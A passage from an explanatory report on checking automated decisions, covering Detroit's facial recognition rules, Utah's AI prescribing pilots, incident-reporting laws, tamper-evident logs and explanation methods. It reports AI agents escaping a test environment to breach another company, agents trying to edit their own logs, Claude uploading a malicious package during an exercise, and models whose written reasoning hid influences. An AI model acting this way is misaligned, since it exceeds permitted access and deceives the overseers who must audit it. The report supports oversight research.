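The two numbers in the suspension rule follow from the error statement. In an ordinary month about 90 flags prove right, and chance alone would rarely move that count outside roughly 70 to 110. A month with fewer than 58, which is 10% of 585, therefore suggests that something has changed. The cause could be a drop in fraud rather than a fault in the software, but the office would want to find out before sending more letters.

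### Detroit's rules on facial recognition

Detroit's police had a written rule to guard against facial recognition errors, but it did not prevent a wrongful arrest. BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet, reports that the city's police oversight board approved a policy in 2019 under which a match was only a lead and could never be the sole basis for an arrest. Analysts had to verify each match, and a supervisor had to approve it. In February 2023, a false match led to the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant.

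The rule had a gap because officers could put the matched person's photograph in a lineup and treat the witness's choice as the second piece of evidence. But the software had selected that face because it resembled the one in the footage, so a witness who picked it added very little evidence. In Robert Williams's case, a shop employee who had not been present at the theft picked his photograph. Police held Williams for thirty hours, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

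Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024. *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024), written by the ACLU, which represented him, sets out the new rules. Police may not hold a lineup based on a facial recognition match unless independent, reliable evidence also links the person to the crime. A match plus a lineup is never enough for an arrest warrant. The detective must write down the other steps that established probable cause, and two supervisors must sign.

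Analysts must also record how many other photographs of the matched person were in the database but did not come up in the search. If the database holds five more pictures of the suspect and the search returned none of them, the match is probably false. When prosecutors charge someone in a case that involved a search, the police must hand over these forms, so the defence may see them too.

All officers receive training on the policy, and investigators who use facial recognition software learn that it misidentifies people of colour more often. The settlement also required an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. If the only evidence had been a match, or a match and a lineup, the police had to tell the prosecutor. A federal court can enforce these terms for four years.

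Searches have become rare since then. Detroit police made 115 requests in 2020, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to BridgeDetroit. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) lists one lead from those nine and no policy violations. In 2020, 60% of requests had produced a possible match. The fall to one in nine is too large to be chance, so analysts may now be rejecting weak candidates, or detectives may be using the tool only when everything else has failed.

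It is less clear that the searches are safer. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction. It had finished the audit of past cases but did not immediately supply the findings. Nine searches without a violation are consistent with a true violation rate as high as 28%. The settlement's clearest effect is that the police hardly use the software. This protects people from false matches, but other cities can't learn from it whether these rules would work at a thousand searches a year.

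### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is trying a procedure that reduces human checking in steps. Since October 2026, it has allowed the company Nolla Health to use its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the patients are adults without severe acne, and the AI can prescribe only creams and other topical products from treatment plans approved in advance.

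The 3/n rule shows what each stage can establish.

| Stage | What the physician does | Serious-error rate still possible if none has appeared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before it goes out | About 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them | About 0.6% |
| Afterwards | Reviews a sample each week | Depends on the size of the sample |

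According to ASCO AI in Oncology, the second stage covered 500 patients. If those are in addition to the first 100, the second figure falls to 0.5%.

So the AI starts to prescribe without prior approval on evidence that, at best, shows serious errors occur in no more than about 3% of cases. That would be reckless for a heart drug, but it seems defensible for a skin cream if a physician looks at the prescription within a day, because most mistakes could be corrected.

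The 3/n figures are also optimistic because they assume that the physician recognises every serious error, yet a bad reaction to a cream might appear only after the review. The AI also works partly from photographs of faces. If only ten of the first 100 patients had dark skin, finding no serious errors among those ten would still be consistent with an error rate as high as about 26% among such patients.

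A staged plan needs a pass mark for moving from one stage to the next. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in earlier use, so the physician might reject about four of the first 100 prescriptions. The pass mark should settle whether four rejections are acceptable. The Utah Department of Commerce set marks for another pilot, which addresses a shortage of mental health care. Physicians must agree with over 98% of the first 250 requests and over 99% of the next 1,000. Even then, a system that passed the first mark with four disagreements could have a true disagreement rate of about 4%.

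Weekly sampling is statistically the weakest part. Suppose the physician checked 20 prescriptions a week and the AI made a serious error in one of every 200. The physician would have about a 10% chance of finding an error in any given week, and would take ten weeks on average to find the first.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to follow its own safety protocol, and every party must sign any change to it. The company is fully responsible for monitoring the system and may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. These clauses address the worry that no one will answer for a failure. However, they bind only under Utah law, and Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology, asked whether the AI is a medical device that needs federal review.

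Physicians have objected to this kind of design before. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about an earlier pilot (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026), in which an AI renews routine prescriptions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, wrote to the state that such plans make human review episodic instead of continuous. That describes the design accurately, but reviewing every prescription indefinitely would remove most of the savings. The better question is whether the sample is large enough to catch the errors that matter. Utah could settle much of the argument by publishing the sample size and the results.

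### Whether human checkers can do the job

All of these procedures rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes, and that person may defer to the system. According to the ACLU of Maryland, in most known wrongful arrests after a false face match, police had been warned that the match was not enough and made the arrest anyway. These cases show that a warning alone is a poor safeguard, but not how often warnings fail, because cases where a warning worked never become wrongful arrests.

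Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies require. Worse, the requirement can make a faulty system look acceptable, because officials can point to the human who supposedly oversees it. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting the algorithm.

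A trial with doctors supports the first half of that argument. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases along with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and knew that such systems make mistakes. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Despite their training, those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors. The trial was small and used written cases rather than real patients. Both groups had AI advice, so the result can't show whether the doctors would have done better without it.

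The simplest procedural safeguard against this is to have the checker reach a judgement before seeing the system's. In the benefits office, hiding the reasons for a flag would only partly achieve this, because the caseworker already knows that every claim in the fraud queue has been flagged. The office could mix 150 randomly chosen unflagged claims into the queue each month without marking them. Caseworkers would still know that the system had flagged most of the queue, but they could no longer assume that it had flagged any particular claim. The extra reading would take about 100 hours a month. After five months, the office would also have the sample of 750 unflagged claims it needs to estimate how much fraud the system misses.

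The office can also plant test cases, as airport X-ray machines do when they insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags to test whether the screener notices. A supervisor could add 20 made-up claims a month that are flagged but plainly honest, and count how many of those flags the caseworkers wrongly confirm. If they made no mistakes in the first month, their error rate could still be 14%. A full year without mistakes, or 240 claims, would lower that figure to just over 1%.

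Override rates take almost no effort to collect, but they mean little without an error statement to compare them with. If 15% of flags are right, careful caseworkers should clear about 85% of flags. Suppose they confirm 300 of the month's 585. At most 90 of those can be real frauds, so the office has accused at least 210 honest people. It can work this out without reopening any files. A clearance rate near 85% is only mildly reassuring, because staff could also reach it by clearing that share of flags at random. Including some obvious frauds among the planted cases would expose this.

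This gives the office a way to find out that its human check is failing, which most of the policies Green surveyed presumably lacked. It does not meet Green's demand that the office justify using the system in the first place.

European law relies heavily on human checking. Article 14 of the AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, override or stop them, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, an awareness the doctors in Pakistan had. The article also requires two people to separately confirm any match made by a system that identifies people remotely by their biometric features before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Neither article requires anyone to measure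 whether the oversight works.

### Reporting incidents

An incident is an event in which a system in use caused harm or came close to it. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and tell the developer and the authorities. The deployer must also tell the developer immediately of any serious incident. Article 72 requires the developer to monitor the system, and Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents to the national regulator. Before telling the regulator, the developer may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

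Three US states have incident rules for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares their rules. California's SB 53 is already in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the Illinois duties start a year later.

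| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
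| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent |

Fines in New York and Illinois can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million.

The definition of an incident matters more than these deadlines. In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate briefly, but California's law did not require it to report the breach (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

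A critical safety incident can arise in four ways, and the breach fits none of them. Two require death or injury, either because someone stole or tampered with the model's weights or because the developer lost control of the model. A third requires harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The possible causes include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, so the breach was the right kind of event, but it did far too little harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. California excludes behaviour within an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were being tested. Arguably the test ended when they got out, but the state would still have to show deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

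New York's shorter deadline would probably have made no difference, since the three laws use largely the same definitions. Those definitions cover disasters but leave out most near misses, which can warn regulators before serious harm occurs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says that California will have to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. An obvious first step would be to widen the definition to cover any unauthorised entry into an outsider's systems, whether or not it happens during a test.

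The benefits office falls outside all three state laws, and Michigan's false accusations would have too. The EU's definition might cover a batch of wrongful accusations if they broke, for example, European law on discrimination or data protection. Outside the EU, the office has to write its own definition. It should include the 40 accusations that a second caseworker stopped before the letters went out, because a less careful caseworker may review the next 40.

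## Keeping records that an outsider can check

A caseworker who follows every instruction in the procedure may be unable to prove it six months later. An outsider can check an old decision only against the records the office saved at the time. The log automatically records what the system received, did and produced, with the time of each event, but staff have to record their own actions.

### Reconstructing one disputed claim

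In the invented benefits office, the system flags a woman's claim on 12 March. A caseworker finds wages she did not declare, and in April the office accuses her of fraud. She disputes the accusation in October. By then the developer has replaced version 3 of the system with version 4, the caseworker has left, and the woman's old employer has corrected its wage report. An auditor needs eight records to work out what happened.

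| Record | Entry for this claim (invented) | What the auditor could not tell without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Flagged 12 March, 09:15 | Which rules and data applied that day |
| Input | The claim form and her letter, as she sent them | Whether she had declared the wages |
| Data sources consulted | The wage database's reply to the system's query | Whether the system used a wrong figure |
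| Model version | Version 3 | Which software to run again |
| Settings | The threshold in use | Whether her score was high enough for a flag |
| Instructions to the model | The text telling a language model how to summarise her letter | Why the summary left out her explanation |
| Output | Her score, the flag and the summary | What the caseworker saw |
| Human action | File opened 14:02, system's reasons opened 14:31, accusation signed 9 April | Whether anyone read the file before agreeing with the system |

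Suppose every record survives except the wage database's reply. The auditor can install version 3, set the old threshold and enter the same form, but has to query the database again. It now returns the corrected wage, and the system does not flag the claim. The employer may have reported a wrong figure in March, or the office's software may have attached someone else's wages to her claim, in which case other people may be affected too. Unless the database keeps its own history, the auditor can't tell which happened. Michigan's fraud system had an import fault roughly like the second.

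The summary of her letter also has to be saved as text, because a language model may summarise the same letter differently the next time. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer may have withdrawn the old version by October.

### Standing documents

A log has an entry for each case. Other documents describe the system over months or years, and an auditor needs both:

- A model card is a developer's summary of what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it fails. A system card does the same for the whole product built around the model.
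- A technical file is a longer and usually confidential account of the design, data and testing.
- A change history gives the date and content of each update.
- A register of known errors lists the faults that the developer or staff have found, the versions affected and the date of any fix.

For the disputed claim, the log records the version, the change history shows how it differed from the previous one, and the register shows whether it had a known fault on 12 March. The office should also use the register when listing known failure types in its error statement.

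### The Post Office's register of known errors

The UK Post Office's Horizon scandal shows what can happen when an organisation withholds its record of known errors from the people it accuses. Horizon, which Fujitsu ran, was ordinary accounting software, not AI. The Post Office introduced it in its branches in 2000. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office made the subpostmaster who ran the branch pay the difference, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters. The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) deals with 42 people convicted between 2003 and 2013.

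Fujitsu held data on every keystroke in every branch, wrote a report on each fault it investigated, and fed these reports into a Known Error Log. The Post Office had a contractual right to all these records. Yet as far as the Court of Appeal knew, none of the 42 defendants received a fault report or an entry from the log.

The defendants therefore had to argue that the computer was wrong without the documents that described its faults. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, from a later civil case, the judge, Fraser (2019), wrote that both sides' computer experts agreed that subpostmasters might be unable to identify some causes of shortfalls from the data they could see. Fraser found 25 bugs that could affect branch accounts, and evidence that 22 of them had caused lasting errors. The Post Office eventually conceded that 39 of the 42 defendants could not have had a fair trial.

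A defendant needed only the register entry that matched their own shortfall. The Post Office's expert argued that most entries described faults with no permanent effect on branch accounts, and he may have been right, since the log had thousands of entries and the court identified only 25 relevant bugs. A register should therefore be searchable by date, version and symptom. The invented office could go further and automatically send each accused claimant the entries for the version that flagged them.

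The keystroke data did not help the defendants either, because the Post Office relied on management reports in disputes. Getting the data from Fujitsu took time and money. When Seema Misra, one of the 42 defendants, asked for Horizon data, Post Office staff objected to the cost, since the contract limited the number of requests each year. Fraser thought the keystroke data was the best evidence available and that the Post Office should have consulted it whenever a subpostmaster disputed a shortfall.

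Even in the civil case, Fujitsu gave the Post Office wrong information about which entries in the Known Error Log still existed. The other side received about 5,000 of them months after the trial closed.

A public inquiry is still examining who knew about the faults in Horizon. *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports its first findings, including that senior people should have known the system was faulty. In July 2026, the inquiry's chair wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) that the remaining five volumes were still some months away.

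### Making records hard to alter

Fujitsu could also change a branch's data without the subpostmaster knowing, and a transaction it inserted would look as though the subpostmaster had made it. The experts in the civil case agreed that any use of tools for changing such data should be auditable, depending on how long the logs lasted and how large they could grow.

The simplest protection is append-only storage, where entries can be added but not changed or deleted. It stops most staff from tampering with the records, but an administrator may be able to switch it off.

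Chained hashes make such changes detectable. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file gives a different string, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same one. In a chained log, the hash of each entry covers both the entry and the hash before it:

hash(n) = H(entry(n), hash(n − 1))

If someone edits the entry for 12 March, its hash and every later hash change. But anyone who controls the whole log can edit the entry and recompute the rest of the chain, which takes less than a second for 10,000 claims.

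So another party has to hold a copy. If the city archive receives only the latest hash each night, that 64-character string is enough to expose any later change to the entries it covers. But the archive needs a copy of the log to restore the original entry, so the invented office sends one. An administrator could still alter an entry during the day, before that night's delivery. More frequent deliveries would shorten this gap.

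None of this shows that the log is complete. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade evidence by who could have altered it undetected, but they treat coverage separately. They cite a verification-tool provider that repeatedly recorded the contents of 3,413 public internet addresses. At 74 addresses, the reading had stopped at exactly the tool's size limit, so a valid hash might have covered only the beginning of a page. Of 298 pages that changed between readings, 294 stayed the same size, so comparing only sizes would have missed nearly all the changes.

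Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state whether the reading finished, which population it came from, and what it left out and why. The benefits office would have to state how many claims arrived each day and why any are missing from the log. An auditor could then compare those counts with the mailroom's register.

### When the system can reach its own log

Unlike a system that only scores claims, an AI agent may be able to edit its own log, because it can run commands and change files, sometimes with the same permissions as the staff member it works for. If the log is on a machine that the agent can write to, the agent can delete an entry or add a false one. Agents have already tried this. An agent could also damage the log by accident, for example while clearing disk space.

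A separate program should record an AI agent's actions and send them to storage that the agent has no permission to change. The agent's own account of its work is still useful for understanding an error, but it can't be the only evidence of what happened.

Organisations that the agent deals with can also keep independent records, as long as they can recognise it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent digitally signed each request it sent to a website, so that the site could verify the request's source. Six agents identified themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome-like browsers. A website's log would be poor evidence of what one of those six did there, because the visit would look like a person's.

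### How long to keep records

The EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to write a technical file before sale and keep it up to date (Article 11), and to build the systems so that they log events automatically (Article 12). The Act and the Illinois law on frontier developers set very different retention periods.

| Rule | Who keeps it | What they keep | How long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
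| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Developer | Technical file and related documents | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Developer | Logs under its control | At least six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Logs under its control | At least six months |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Annual audit report | The life of the model plus five years |

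A six-month retention period is too short for the disputed claim. The office could delete the log entry for 12 March in mid-September, a few weeks before the claimant objects, while the developer's technical file would last for years. The auditor would then know how version 3 worked in general, but not how it handled her claim. Articles 19 and 26 require a period that suits the system's purpose, so a regulator could argue that a benefits office needs a longer one. Other laws, especially on data protection, can also change the period.

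Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their biometric features. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A similar list for benefits systems would be easy to write.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's rule on keeping audit reports, which applies to the audits that become compulsory in 2028. An audit report contains much less than the evidence behind it. If developers keep only the report, a later auditor could read the conclusion but not recheck it.

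A better rule would tie retention to the time people have to challenge a decision. The office could keep ordinary entries until the last date for an appeal, and the records behind an accusation for much longer. The Court of Appeal heard the Horizon cases in 2021, up to 18 years after the convictions.

### Privacy, cost and legal exposure

Privacy is the best argument against keeping everything. A complete log contains the incomes, addresses and family circumstances of everyone who files a claim, and the office's suspicions about them. Someone could steal it, or another department could ask for it. To reduce the risk, the office can delete the full files of unflagged claimants early, once it has drawn its sample for estimating missed fraud, and keep only the time, version and score.

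The office can delete a file without breaking the chain of hashes if the chain contains a hash of each file instead of the file itself. It should add a secret random number to each file before hashing it, and delete that number along with the file. Otherwise, someone could guess a short file's contents and confirm the guess by hashing it.

The office can also arrange the hashes as a tree by repeatedly hashing them together in pairs until only one is left. An auditor could then use about 14 hashes to confirm that one claimant's file belongs to a month's log of 10,000 files, without seeing anyone else's file.

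Storing the records is cheap. At one megabyte per claim, the office would need about 120 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory card. Retrieving them can cost far more, as the Post Office's contract with Fujitsu showed, so the office should agree on the retrieval price before it signs a contract with a developer. Ideally, that contract would let auditors and accused claimants get records free of charge and without a yearly limit.

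Organisations also worry that records will help people sue them. In 2010, a Post Office manager considering an independent review of Horizon warned that the results would have to go to the courts. He thought any sign of doubt about the system would stop all the Post Office's prosecutions. The Post Office did not commission a review until 2012. In 2013, its outside lawyer, Simon Clarke, heard that someone had ordered staff to shred the minutes of a meeting about Horizon's faults. Clarke warned that a decision not to record or keep such material could amount to a conspiracy to pervert the course of justice.

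The manager was probably right that a review would have threatened the prosecutions, but that was a reason to hold one. Even an office whose accusations are accurate needs complete records, because it can't prove it was right without them. It can reasonably keep its lawyers' advice confidential, but it should disclose any fault that may have changed someone's result.

### What developers publish

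The office can create its own logs, but it depends on the developer for most of the standing documents. The largest developers of general-purpose models publish fairly little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information they could disclose. The average score was about 40, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. Information about use and effects matters most for checking systems in use.

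The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the criteria changed in 2025, and the index also added companies. Some of the decline is real, because some companies stopped publishing information they used to publish. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it didn't in 2025. The scores also partly reflect effort, since companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher.

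Agents have worse documentation of the kind an auditor needs. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of the 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Only four agents had a system card of their own. Most of the others run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a buyer may find a card for the model but none for the product built on it. Ten agents gave users a detailed trace of their actions. Twelve either offered no way to monitor usage or only notified users when they reached a limit.

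These figures describe public documents at the end of 2025. Business customers may get more under contract, but for many business agents Staufer and colleagues could not tell whether customers can monitor individual runs. An office considering buying an agent should ask to see the complete log of one test case before signing.

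## Explaining a decision after it has been made

The invented office's log shows that its system flagged the woman's claim on 12 March, but not why. The claimant needs to know which facts counted against her so that she can contest the accusation. The caseworker needs the reason to judge whether to trust this flag. An investigator wants to find the cause, because a fault that produced one wrong flag may have produced hundreds.

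One explanation rarely serves everyone who needs one. If the office tells the claimant that her wages did not match the wage database, she can send in her payslips, but the investigator still has to find out where the wrong figure came from.

### Models simple enough to read

Some models need no separate explanation because they are short enough to read. Suppose the office used a scorecard that gave a claim two points for a recent change of address, three for wages missing from the form and one for a new bank account, and flagged every claim with five or more. The claimant could add up her own points. This explanation is faithful because it is the calculation that produced the flag.

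The scorecard doesn't show whether the wage figure was right, or whether people who move house cheat more often than others. Few people could follow one with 300 lines, and nobody could follow the billions of numbers in a language model that summarises letters. The remaining methods are for systems like these.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have altered the result. If a model has flagged a claim, for example, software changes an input in a copy of the claim, runs the model again, and repeats until it finds the smallest change that removes the flag. The software needs only black-box access (the ability to submit inputs and see outputs) to the version of the model that made the decision.

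Suppose the woman's claim scored 0.60 and the threshold was 0.50. Her score would have been 0.30 if the wage report had matched her form, and 0.20 if she had not recently moved. Either change would have removed the flag, so the office has two true explanations. The one about wages would help her find the error, but she can't do much with the one about moving. An office that wanted to avoid a dispute could send her only the explanation about moving.

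A poorly designed search can also produce an impossible person, such as a 25-year-old with 20 years of work history. The software should test only changes that could occur in a real claim.

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs. A common approach uses Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a joint payoff among players. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* describes two widely used tools, SHAP and LIME, which researchers have applied to predictions of sepsis and death. SHAP uses Shapley values, while LIME fits a simple model to the system's behaviour on cases similar to the one being explained.

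The woman's claim has a baseline score of 0.10 with neither the recent move nor the wage mismatch. The score is 0.30 with the move alone, 0.20 with the mismatch alone and 0.60 with both. The Shapley method adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A first, then B | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B first, then A | 0.40 | 0.10 |
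| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

So the method assigns 0.30 to A and 0.20 to B, which together account for the full 0.50 between the baseline and her score. Alone, A would have added only 0.20 and B only 0.10. The other 0.20 arises only when they occur together, and the method splits it equally between them. A caseworker who sees only the final figures can't tell that neither factor alone would have led to a flag.

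The number of combinations doubles with each extra factor and passes a billion at 30, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. Someone also has to decide what "without A" means. The software might substitute the average claimant's address history or that of someone who has never moved, and the choice changes the result. Some substitutions create claims unlike any in the model's training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats this as a basic failing of methods that remove or replace inputs. It also faults gradient methods, which measure how the score responds to a tiny change in an input, because a tiny change is not the change a person has in mind.

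Even exact Shapley values don't show that a decision was justified. The 0.20 for wages shows that the system used the wage report, but the report was wrong. The 0.30 for moving shows that the system counts a move against claimants. It doesn't show that movers commit more fraud or that the office may lawfully treat them with more suspicion. To justify the accusation, the office would need correct data, checked cases linking those facts to fraud, and evidence that she knew her form was false. *Data over dialogue* (2025) argues that in medical AI the focus on explanation has led people to neglect justification.

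After-the-fact explanations can also be unreliable. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists instability and limited fidelity to the model among their failings. An organisation can also make them misleading on purpose, by choosing a flattering baseline or by building a system that detects an explanation tool's artificial test cases and behaves well only on those. An auditor should choose the settings independently and check the explanations against pairs of real claims from the log.

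### Re-running the case with changes

An investigator with the saved input, settings and model version can rerun the case, changing one thing at a time. Unlike the search for a counterfactual, this tests a particular suspicion about the cause, and the investigator can change the instructions or the order of documents as well as the claimant's data.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) advises against treating a single run as definitive, because a language model's output varies. Suppose the summary of the woman's letter leaves out her explanation in 30 of 50 runs, but in only 10 of 50 when it comes first in the letter. A gap that large would very rarely occur by chance, so the explanation's position probably matters.

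In 2026, re-running helped overturn a developer's own explanation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in July that Claude had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The company at first said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation, which is what Claude had written in its reasoning. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

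In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident, in isolation, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, while the original model had clearly made that judgment at only about 1% of its reasoning steps.

The researchers then returned to the point just before the model committed to the upload and edited the evidence available to it. When they strengthened the signs that the system was real, the share of runs in which the model stated in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

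If the stated belief had been the main cause, changing it should have changed the actions. Certainty did matter, because a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped all uploads by the original route, but in 22% of those runs the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

In these experiments, Anthropic could not recreate the original environment exactly, and each re-run began partway through, so earlier misbehaviour may have influenced what followed. The company was also investigating its own product. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to conduct an independent investigation.

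### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This can reveal mistakes that are not visible in the answer. But the model produces it in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that it explains what drove the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test.

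| Problem | Test |
| --- | --- |
| The model has in effect settled on an answer and then writes reasons for it | Plant a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model needs the written steps to compute the answer, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter or remove steps, and check whether performance falls as expected |
| The exact wording carries hidden content | Paraphrase the reasoning, and check whether performance falls |

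Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known test with planted cues in 2025. They asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint pointing to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning disclosed the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

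Young applied a similar test to 12 open-weight models. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not clearly disclose more often.

These rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version, almost twice its earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was more generous, and the developer may have updated the model. Two ways of judging the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. In some cases, a model may also have switched to the hinted answer by chance, so there was no influence to disclose. None of these figures should be quoted as a model's general honesty rate.

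Models disclosed a hint from stolen answer keys 79.4% of the time, but a professor's opinion only 53.9% of the time and a hint about their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. A benefits file may well contain something like the professor's opinion, such as a note that a previous caseworker suspected fraud. The office should test whether such notes change the system's output, because the reasoning may not mention them.

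A reader who sees only the final answer learns even less. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers. If the office gives claimants only the reasons stated in the answer, it may leave out an influence that was plain in the reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any short account of a huge computation leaves things out. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. In many of their settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

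In close to 90% of cases where the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model disclosed it in at least one of 16 attempts. Extra attempts barely raised the disclosure rate when the hint was in the question's metadata.

Their objection is sound about how models work, but it helps the claimant less. She will get one letter, not 16, and if it leaves out the deciding factor, she has nothing to contest, whatever the reason for the omission.

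Another approach is to test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the system will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short profiles, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and collected their answers and explanations. Other models then predicted how each one would answer for a slightly different profile, first without the explanation and then with it. If explanations raise the share of correct predictions from 80% to 84%, they provide a fifth of the possible improvement. The models' own explanations provided between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement, and improved predictions more than explanations written by other models did.

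But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle that it should not intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle was plausible, and only the second case showed that GPT-5.2 had not based its first choice on it. An auditor of the benefits system could run the same test by swapping the sex on a sample of claims.

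No single test is conclusive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that each test relies on its own assumptions and that the tests' results can differ between tasks and models.

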